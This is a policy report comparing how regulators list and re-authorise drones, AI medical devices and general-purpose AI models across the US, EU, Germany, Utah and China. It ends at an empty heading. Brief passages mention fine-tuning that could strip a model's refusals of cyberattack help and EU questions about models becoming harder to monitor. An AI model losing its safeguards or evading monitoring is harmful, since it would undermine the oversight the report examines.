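With a ground score of 4 and air risk *c*, the company needs level IV. The parachute doesn't change this, because a ground score of 5 would give the same level. If the company uses local traffic data to persuade the authority that crewed aircraft rarely fly that low over the suburb, the air risk falls to *b* and the level to III. The parachute then matters, because without it the company would still need level IV.

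The level determines how strictly the company must meet 17 safety objectives, and how much proof it needs. The objectives include maintenance, crew training and the competence of the drone's manufacturer. For low assurance, the company's own declaration may be enough. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence such as test results, and high assurance requires a check by a competent third party. At level IV, the EU's aviation safety agency generally has to verify the drone's design, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. The company must separately show that it can keep the drone from straying into higher-risk neighbouring areas.

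Some changes in capability affect the SORA result. If an update raised the drone's top speed to 40 metres per second, the initial ground score would rise from 6 to 7, and the company would need level IV again. An operator must also apply for an updated authorisation if it significantly changes the operation or the precautions listed in the authorisation. New software for opening the parachute could therefore require a fresh application, even if the drone's name and route stayed the same. It is less clear whether retrained navigation software would require one, because it changes neither score. The authority would find out about the retraining in advance only if the company treated it as a significant change or the authorisation contained a condition about software.

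Preparing an assessment for every new type of flight is slow, so an operator with a sufficiently strong organisation can apply for a light UAS operator certificate. The certificate can allow it to approve some or all of its own operations without applying each time. The authority then has to judge how well the operator makes decisions, much as a vehicle authority does when auditing a carmaker's procedures for software updates.

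### The proposed Part 108

The FAA plans to replace many waivers for flight beyond the pilot's sight with a general rule, Part 108. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and the final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the final rule was legally due. The details below come from the proposal and could change.

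A manufacturer would declare that its drone met standards accepted by the FAA, and the agency would accept the aircraft without full type certification. An operator would then need either a permit or a certificate. Permits would suit smaller operations, such as a delivery company flying up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds. Certificates would allow larger operations, with closer FAA scrutiny and a formal safety management system. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects that the rule could make such flights routine in emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics.

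The proposal would let operators share the cost of evidence about an aircraft, as the News Media Coalition wanted for waivers. Mistakes in that evidence would also be more serious, because many companies might rely on a single acceptance. Much will depend on which design changes require the manufacturer to return to the FAA. Software matters far more for a drone that flies itself out of the pilot's sight than for a declaration about radio broadcasts.

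A general rule also has to decide whether drones or crewed aircraft give way, a question that a waiver can often avoid by limiting flights to a quiet area. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. They would not have to do so when using airports or heliports, in some controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the consultation on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

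### The Pentagon's list of cleared drones

Two other American lists affect which drones people can buy, but their purpose is national security. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026) explains that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, started the Blue UAS programme in 2020. Congress had just prohibited the Pentagon from using certain foreign-made drones, and military buyers needed to know which drones they could use. The programme began with a handful of models and later expanded.

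A drone must meet security criteria to join the list, so clearance is mainly evidence about its suppliers and its protection against interference. Clearance does not show that the drone can fly safely over a street, and a civilian operator still needs any permission the FAA requires. A drone could also have an accepted FAA declaration but be ineligible for clearance. The drone in the parachute case was made by DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, but this did not affect the injury test.

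The Defense Contract Management Agency now keeps the list and a companion list of compliant components and software. It is unclear whether a drone automatically keeps its clearance after a change to its firmware, the software built into the device. This matters more for security than for an injury test, because an update can make the drone send data to a new server or give intruders a way in without visibly changing the drone.

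### The FCC's list of excluded drones

The Federal Communications Commission's Covered List excludes products rather than approving them. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, October 2026) describes how the list expanded from particular high-risk suppliers to whole categories of foreign-made technology. For drones, the main test is now where the aircraft or its critical components were made. Officials can exclude a model without finding a weakness in it.

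The exceptions reintroduce some assessment of the product. The FCC (2026) exempts drones on the Blue UAS list, certain toy drones, any drone with a Conditional Approval from the defence or homeland security department and, until 2028, drones that count as domestic products under federal purchasing rules.

An applicant for a Conditional Approval must describe its ownership and manufacturing, the country of origin of every component, and its plan to move production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones*. By 21 July 2026, 15 companies had such approvals for drones or drone components. The approvals were originally due to end on 31 December 2026, but they now last as long as the company keeps to its production plan, subject to "updated vetting" of the product. If the company abandons the plan,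 or the government finds a false statement in the application, the product goes back on the Covered List.

These approvals are individual authorisations with conditions, but the main condition concerns where the company builds its drones. A company could comply fully and still release software that made its drone much more autonomous. Most entries on the FCC's list name a product or series. One name, from Sees.ai, includes "v.USA. 1.0", but the list does not otherwise tie approvals to firmware versions. The updated vetting might examine software, but the FCC does not explain in its notice how often the vetting will happen or what would prompt it.

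The restrictions do not stop people from flying drones they already own. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that companies can also continue to import and sell models that the FCC authorised before adding them to the list, but need authorisation for any new model or variant. In July, however, the FCC proposed to stop the import and marketing of previously authorised drones, components and video surveillance equipment from nine companies, including XAG, which makes agricultural drones, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the FCC has also asked for comments on banning sales of foreign "military-grade" drones.

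Autonomy Global's *10 Things You Were Afraid to Ask* explains that the FCC counts software changes as modifications, and that manufacturers of covered drones lost the usual route for making modifications. Applied strictly, a rule meant to reduce security risks could have stopped manufacturers from fixing security holes in drones already in use. The FCC therefore issued a waiver that lets previously authorised drones receive software and firmware updates, including security patches and compatibility changes, until at least 1 January 2029, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*.

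The FCC has been stricter about hardware changes. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC for the first time allowed a company to modify the hardware of a robotics product authorised before the restrictions. Permanent rules for such products are still pending. If the FCC neither adopts them nor extends the software waiver, owners of older foreign drones could lose security updates after 2028, although they would still be allowed to fly the drones.

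## Medical devices: individual authorisation with changes approved in advance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorises each AI device for an intended use, the purpose its maker claims for it. A change that could significantly affect how well a device works generally needs another review, so American device law covers some updates that the vehicle and drone rules do not. A maker can avoid that review by getting the change approved in advance, but few have done so.

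### What the FDA's list records

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices is only informational, though people easily mistake it for an approved list. Removing a device from it would not make the device unlawful to sell. The FDA says it finds devices mainly by searching its published decision summaries for AI-related terms and by checking each device's classification. A device may therefore be missing because its maker described the software in other words. Others are missing because the FDA has not yet published their summaries. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that a July 2025 update added 211 devices the FDA had cleared since the previous September. Some had presumably been on sale for months before they were listed.

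A hospital may also use AI that will never appear on the list because it is not legally a medical device. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress has excluded several kinds of software, including wellness apps, administrative tools and some programs that advise doctors and let them independently review the basis for the advice.

The list has columns for the decision date, submission number, device name, company, specialist panel and product code, but none for recalls, change plans or the version now in use. The entries are also uneven. Philips' EPIQ and Affiniti ultrasound systems appear five times between April and July 2025, under five submission numbers, while a single Samsung entry covers ten ultrasound models. Only a few device names include a software version.

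According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that analyses the FDA's list, the list had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, the latest for a decision on 29 June. Each entry records a decision, so there are probably fewer distinct products.

### Three routes to the market

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, notes that most of the devices came through the 510(k) route. Strictly, the FDA "clears" these devices and reserves "approval" for the high-risk devices that go through premarket approval. The third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

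| Route | What the maker must show | What a significant change needs |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale | Usually a new 510(k) |
| De Novo | The device is safe and effective under rules that the FDA sets for the new category | Usually a 510(k) |
| Premarket approval | The device itself is safe and effective, generally with clinical evidence | A supplement to the approval |

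A system for detecting diabetic eye disease, developed by IDx and now sold as LumineticsCore, shows how the routes differ. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph a patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the photographs.

Nothing equivalent was on the market, so the law put the system in the high-risk class by default. IDx used the De Novo route to ask the FDA to treat it as moderate-risk, and the FDA agreed in April 2018.

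Abràmoff and colleagues described the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at primary care clinics. After standard training, clinic staff like those who would use the software in practice took the photographs for it. Certified photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same patients. Graders at a specialist centre in Wisconsin used those images to decide who had the disease, and the trial compared the software's results with their decisions.

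The software correctly flagged 87.2% of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity), against a target of 85%. It correctly cleared 90.7% of people without more than mild disease (its specificity), against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target. The system produced a usable result for 96.1% of patients.

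How useful these results are depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people and 240 have the disease, about the same proportion as in the trial. The software would refer 209 of the 240 and miss 31. It would also refer about 71 people who did not have the disease, so about three in four referrals would be correct. If only 100 of the 1,000 had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them and about 84 people without it, so nearly half the referrals would be unnecessary.

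Once the FDA had created the new category, other makers could use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with IDx's, as Eyenuk did in 2020. The rules for the category still require each maker to supply clinical data on its own product, including sensitivity and specificity, so Eyenuk could not rely on IDx's trial alone. For many other kinds of software, such as programs that measure structures on a scan, a maker may be able to get 510(k) clearance with tests on stored images.

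If the system had stayed in the high-risk class, IDx would have needed premarket approval. The same trial might have been enough, but the company would have faced closer scrutiny of its manufacturing and stricter rules on later changes.

The routes also take different amounts of time. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* reports that the median review of a standard 510(k) took 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026. The two De Novo reviews completed that quarter took 328 and 485 days. A special 510(k), which a maker can use for some changes to its own device, took a median of 29 days.

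### When a software change needs a new submission

A maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 explains how to apply this test to software. A maker generally does not need a new submission for a change that only closes a security hole or restores the software to the specification the FDA cleared. It probably does need one if the change creates a new risk of serious harm, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect how well the device performs its medical task.

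If the maker of the eye system retrained the software to catch noticeably more disease, it would normally need a new 510(k), because the change would be significant even if it benefited every patient. A carmaker applying UN Regulation 156 to better lane-detection software has more room to conclude that the old approval still covers the new version.

The maker still decides first whether a change is significant. If it decides the change is not significant, it records its reasons and releases the update. The FDA may not see that record until it inspects the company.

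Because every significant retraining needs a submission, makers have a reason not to update their software. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, notes that makers generally lock their models after authorisation. Locking a model prevents bad updates, but the model may become less accurate as hospitals change their scanners or treat different patients.

### The three parts of a change plan

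The FDA reviews a change plan along with the original device. Its current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers all three routes. An earlier version with the same title (2024) divides a plan into three parts.

One example is Fibresolve, software from the Californian company IMVARIA that examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version, with a change plan, through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which IMVARIA developed under the plan.

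The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, must be specific enough for the FDA to judge what could go wrong. In one planned change, IMVARIA added a second model that considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the scan. A promise to "improve accuracy with new data" would give the FDA much less to assess.

The modification protocol describes how, for each change, the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. Fibresolve's protocol prohibited using the same patient's data for both training and testing. The new version had to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. IMVARIA also had to show that neither figure was more than 10 percentage points lower than in version 1, and check the results for different groups of patients.

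In the impact assessment, the maker compares the modified device with the original and sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the protocol controls those risks, and how the changes might affect one another. One risk for Fibresolve was that some patients would have no lung-capacity measurement, so IMVARIA kept version 1 for those patients.

A plan becomes part of the device once the FDA authorises it. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, write that the maker must implement the changes exactly as the plan specifies. A competitor seeking to show that its product is substantially equivalent must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one updated under the plan.

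### An update inside the plan

IMVARIA trained version 2 on the same patients as version 1, then tested both versions on a separate group of 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 identified 34 of the 83, and version 2 identified 37. Among the other 217 patients, version 1 correctly ruled out the disease in 188 and version 2 in 191.

Sensitivity therefore rose by 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 9.1. Since the interval excluded a fall of 10 points, version 2 passed the sensitivity test. It also passed the specificity test. The plan required only that version 2 be acceptably close to version 1. The results do not show that it is better, because differences this small could easily be due to chance.

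The 10-point margin is generous for a device that finds fewer than half of the cases. If version 2 had found three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval for the change in sensitivity would have run from a fall of 9.1 points to a rise of 1.2. Version 2 would still have passed the comparison, although it might have failed the separate requirement to show sensitivity above 30%.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, compared version 2 with the version the FDA originally authorised. If IMVARIA instead compared each further update only with the previous version, several small declines could add up to a large one without any update failing the test.

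Using the same 300 patients makes the comparison fair, but their records date from 2005 to 2018 and may not reflect current scanners and patients. If IMVARIA kept using them to test updates, it could also gradually tune the software to those patients. In patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases, which the overall result does not show.

### Updates outside the plan

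Researchers have also used a version of Fibresolve to predict which patients will die. If IMVARIA retrained the software to show doctors this prediction, the device would have a new intended use in addition to helping diagnose a disease. A change plan does not cover new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. IMVARIA would need a new submission even if the retrained software used the same scans and much of the same code, and performed very well.

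An update can also fall outside the plan because its test results miss the acceptance criteria. Suppose version 2 had identified ten fewer patients than version 1. Sensitivity would have fallen by 12 points, and the update would have failed. IMVARIA could not have released it by arguing that better specificity made up for the loss. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a maker needs a new submission if a change cannot meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria, even if the plan describes the change.

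### Why few devices have change plans

In a 2026 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases to identify 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had a change plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

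They also found a list of modifications disclosed for 90% of the 43 plans, a testing protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74%, and an impact assessment for 72%. For roughly four devices, an outsider could therefore learn that the FDA had approved future changes but not what those changes were. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned modifications, the required performance, and how the maker will test the modifications and inform users, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a set of guiding principles.

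Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a missed opportunity and concluded that makers face "unidentified barriers". Inexperience did not seem to be the main barrier, because makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, an article on EU law, suggests another explanation. A plan covers only the changes a maker can foresee when it applies, and makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee them. The proposed EU reform would introduce similar plans for medical devices, so it may have the same problem.

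There are other possible reasons. A maker that expects to update its software only once may choose a special 510(k), which can take about a month, rather than agree every test in advance. Some makers may not plan to retrain their models at all. The FDA published its first final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so most devices in the study probably went through review before then. The share could rise as makers become familiar with the guidance.

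To avoid repeated reviews, the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA in October 2025 to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review if they met certain conditions. Makers that already held a clearance for similar software could then have released new products without another review, relying partly on their own monitoring after sale. The FDA would have relied more on trust in the maker, much as vehicle regulators do when they audit a carmaker's update procedures.

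The FDA refused a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. The FDA also argued that a company may hold a clearance without being skilled or even experienced in developing the device, as Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It suggested change plans instead, which would help a maker update an existing device but not launch a new one.

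### The clinical evidence behind authorisations

Recent audits suggest that the eye-disease trial was unusual. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications related to 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

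An earlier audit had more favourable results because it used a looser standard. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 devices when the FDA cleared them. Such a study can show that software reads scans accurately without showing that using it helps patients. Even the eye-disease trial measured accuracy and did not follow patients to see whether the system saved their sight.

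The lack of outcome trials is more worrying for software that decides who sees a specialist than for the MRI scanners on the FDA's list that use AI to produce clearer pictures. Few people would expect the maker of each scanner to show that it reduces deaths. Ordóñez, one of the researchers on the 2026 audit, told AuntMinnie that 510(k) clearance shows that a device is equivalent to an existing one, not that using it makes patients better off. Ordóñez advises buyers to ask whether the patients in the maker's tests resemble their own, and who was excluded.

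AI medical devices with no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive's report on a *JAMA Health Forum* study published in August 2025. The study covered 950 devices and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. This is some evidence that testing matters, but it does not prove that trials would have prevented the recalls, since makers may be more likely to test some kinds of device than others.

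### Monitoring devices in hospitals

Recalls and reports of harm are poor at revealing gradual decline, because software that slowly gets worse at reading scans may never cause a single incident that anyone has to report. The FDA has hired ECRI, an independent non-profit that researches medical safety, to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. Participating hospitals will provide 12 months of data, and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). ECRI will publish the results in an online tool for regulators, makers and hospitals.

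Hospital data will reveal the eye-disease system's false alarms more readily than the cases it misses. A specialist soon discovers the mistake when the system refers a healthy patient, but a patient with the disease whom it clears may not have another eye examination for a year. Unless hospitals recheck a sample of the patients the software clears, they could miss many of these cases. ECRI's laboratory tests may help if they use images with known diagnoses.

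Generative AI, which can produce text in response to almost any question, will be harder to authorise in this way. A maker can measure an eye test's sensitivity against a known diagnosis, but for a chatbot that discusses any symptom, the maker and the FDA would first have to agree on which conversations to test. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised a device that used generative AI. That August the FDA published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risk of such devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

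### Germany's provisional entries

Germany's Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices keeps a directory of health apps that doctors can prescribe and public health insurers must pay for. The directory gives makers time to gather clinical evidence, but an app must meet European device rules before it can be listed. The directory controls reimbursement rather than sale, so a maker can lawfully sell an unlisted app to people who pay for it themselves.

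For a permanent entry, the maker must show that the app benefits patients, either medically or by improving how they receive or manage their care. A maker that does not yet have enough evidence can apply for a provisional entry, normally for up to 12 months, if it has preliminary data that make a benefit plausible and a plan for a proper study. The institute can extend this period by up to another 12 months, but it removes the app if the maker fails to prove the benefit.

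In contrast, FDA clearance does not usually expire if the maker never studies patient outcomes. Germany's approach gives makers a strong reason to finish their studies, but insurers may spend a year or two paying for an app that turns out not to help.

Makers must also tell the institute about significant changes to a listed app. If a maker replaces the app's main exercises during the provisional period, the study's results may cover a mixture of two products.

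### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

Utah is gradually reducing human review as an AI system treats more patients. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The pilot thus combines an individual authorisation for one company with an approved list of drugs. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for long-term conditions, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

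For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before the patient can get it. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

These numbers are large enough for physicians to find common mistakes. If they found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. With none in 500, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. A rare allergic reaction or dangerous drug interaction might not appear, although limiting the AI to acne creams and gels makes serious harm less likely.

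A software update could undermine the staged review. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the physicians' earlier checks would provide little evidence about the new model, yet most of its prescriptions could go out without review. Utah could guard against this by restarting the count after a material change, or by requiring the company to test the new model on the earlier cases before using it. Restarting the count would be safer, but it would give Nolla a reason to delay useful updates.

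## General-purpose AI models: registers and reporting duties in the EU, China and California

An American authorisation for a medical device covers an intended use, but a general-purpose AI model has no single use to approve, because it can write code, discuss symptoms and operate other software. The EU, China and California each require companies to give information about such models to officials or the public. Only China's scheme works much like an approved list. The EU's list is meant to identify models whose developers have extra duties, and California has no list.

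### The EU's list of models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it, and adds more if the model poses "systemic risk". This means a risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI acting outside human control. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains that the law presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic computer calculations.

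Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) used in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice can be due before the model exists. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification from the provider,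 even if the model is below the threshold. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can count towards that decision.

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list identifies models that could cause large-scale harm. Less capable models are not listed and can be released with fewer duties. Inclusion does not mean that anyone has found a model safe, so a hospital or ministry could not use the list to choose safe models.

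As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have published the list. Its July announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), refers to guidelines, templates and codes of practice but not to a list of models. The Commission is reviewing the threshold, so it may change. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, which would mean the list no longer singled out the most capable models.

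### The model report under the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. They can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Providers that have not signed must show compliance another way.

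A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security writes a general framework for managing risk and a separate report on each model. The model report describes the versions the company plans to release and how they differ, the risks it identified, its tests and its safeguards. The company must also justify in the report its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, which makes the report similar to a safety case. The company normally gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

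The Code deals with changes in capability more directly than most of the vehicle and drone rules. A company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for release. Further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer can all do this. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

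Suppose an update lets a model operate a computer unattended for hours, when it previously needed a person to approve each step. The name and the underlying model stay the same, but the company tested for misuse on the assumption that somebody would be watching, so it would almost certainly have to revise its report before release. A less visible change, such as retraining that makes the model somewhat better at finding software flaws, is more open to dispute, and the company is the first to judge whether it requires a revision.

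The AI Office can tell from the report which versions the company assessed, but outsiders usually cannot. Under the Code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details.

The EU also requires every provider to publish a summary of the content used to train its models. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that it was often unclear which models a summary covered. Google had published one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral had published separate summaries for models within a family. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers could not tell whether Sol needed its own.

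### When a modified model gets a new provider

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as legally the same when its original provider develops it further, even after release. An update may still require a new version of the model report.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

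| Compute used to train the original | Compute used for the modification | Threshold | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Unknown, but a model with systemic risk | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes |

In the third case, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The result in the fourth case is odd, because if the company later learned that the original had taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its modification would be only 13% of that, well below the threshold.

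The threshold is convenient because a company can calculate whether a modification will reach it before starting work, without testing anything. But the amount of compute used is not a measure of how the modification affects the model. The first modification in the table used less than 1% of the original compute, which could be more than enough to train a model to stop refusing requests for help with cyberattacks. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a small modification was significant, though a company relying on the figure would have little reason to expect that.

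Successive modifications could also add a large amount of compute without making any company a provider. Suppose one company adds 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the original model in the table, and a second adds 1.2 × 10²⁵ to the result. If each compares its addition with the compute of the model it started from, the additions are 30% and 31%, so neither company becomes a provider, although together they have added 70% of the original compute.

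### EU enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The AI Office can now demand information, test models itself and require a provider to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

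The Commission therefore has no veto before release, but it can act against a model afterwards. It prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

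*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. No fine or forced withdrawal appears to have followed by early December.

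Much of the evidence still comes from the companies. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found. A provider that underestimated its training compute might never notify the Commission, so its model could be missing from the list.

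Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that even an honest report depends on choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that companies do not have to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. Better access could also help. The AI Office has asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of these models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

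### China's filing of public AI services

China regulates both the service that people use and the model behind it. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That description is broad enough to cover most public chatbots. The measures do not apply to AI that a company uses only internally.

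*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide to China's AI rules, describes the same test in earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, from 2022, and synthetic media, from 2023. Both require filing when a service could shape opinion or mobilise the public.

Providers file through their local internet regulator, and the Cyberspace Administration of China completes the filing nationally, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only registers the app with the local regulator and doesn't have to repeat the work on the underlying model.

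China's regulator publishes a list of the services that have completed its filing procedure. The list works much like an approved list, because a company that must file cannot lawfully run its service for the public without doing so. The law calls the list a record of filings, and the Chinese term for the procedure, *bei'an*, means filing for the record rather than licensing.

China's generative AI registry has grown quickly. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing and local regulators had registered 435 apps or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 services added in September and October included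 three that run on mobile phones and one designed for humanlike interaction.

### China's test questions

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets out what the security assessment should cover. It identifies 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and, for specialised services, inaccurate answers. The provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on TC260-003, took effect in November 2025.

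The provider prepares at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and tests the service on a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and tests at least 300 of each. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

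With the minimum sample sizes, a service can therefore give up to 100 unacceptable answers in the main test and still pass. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and may refuse at most 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all sensitive topics.

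These are clearer targets than the EU's requirement that remaining risk be "acceptable", and an official can check the results fairly easily. But a fixed pass mark can hide a decline. A service that gave 30 unacceptable answers before an update and 90 after it would pass both times, even though its failure rate had tripled. The questions also mainly test the service's answers, which might not change if an update let it operate a computer unattended for hours.

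### What a model change triggers in China

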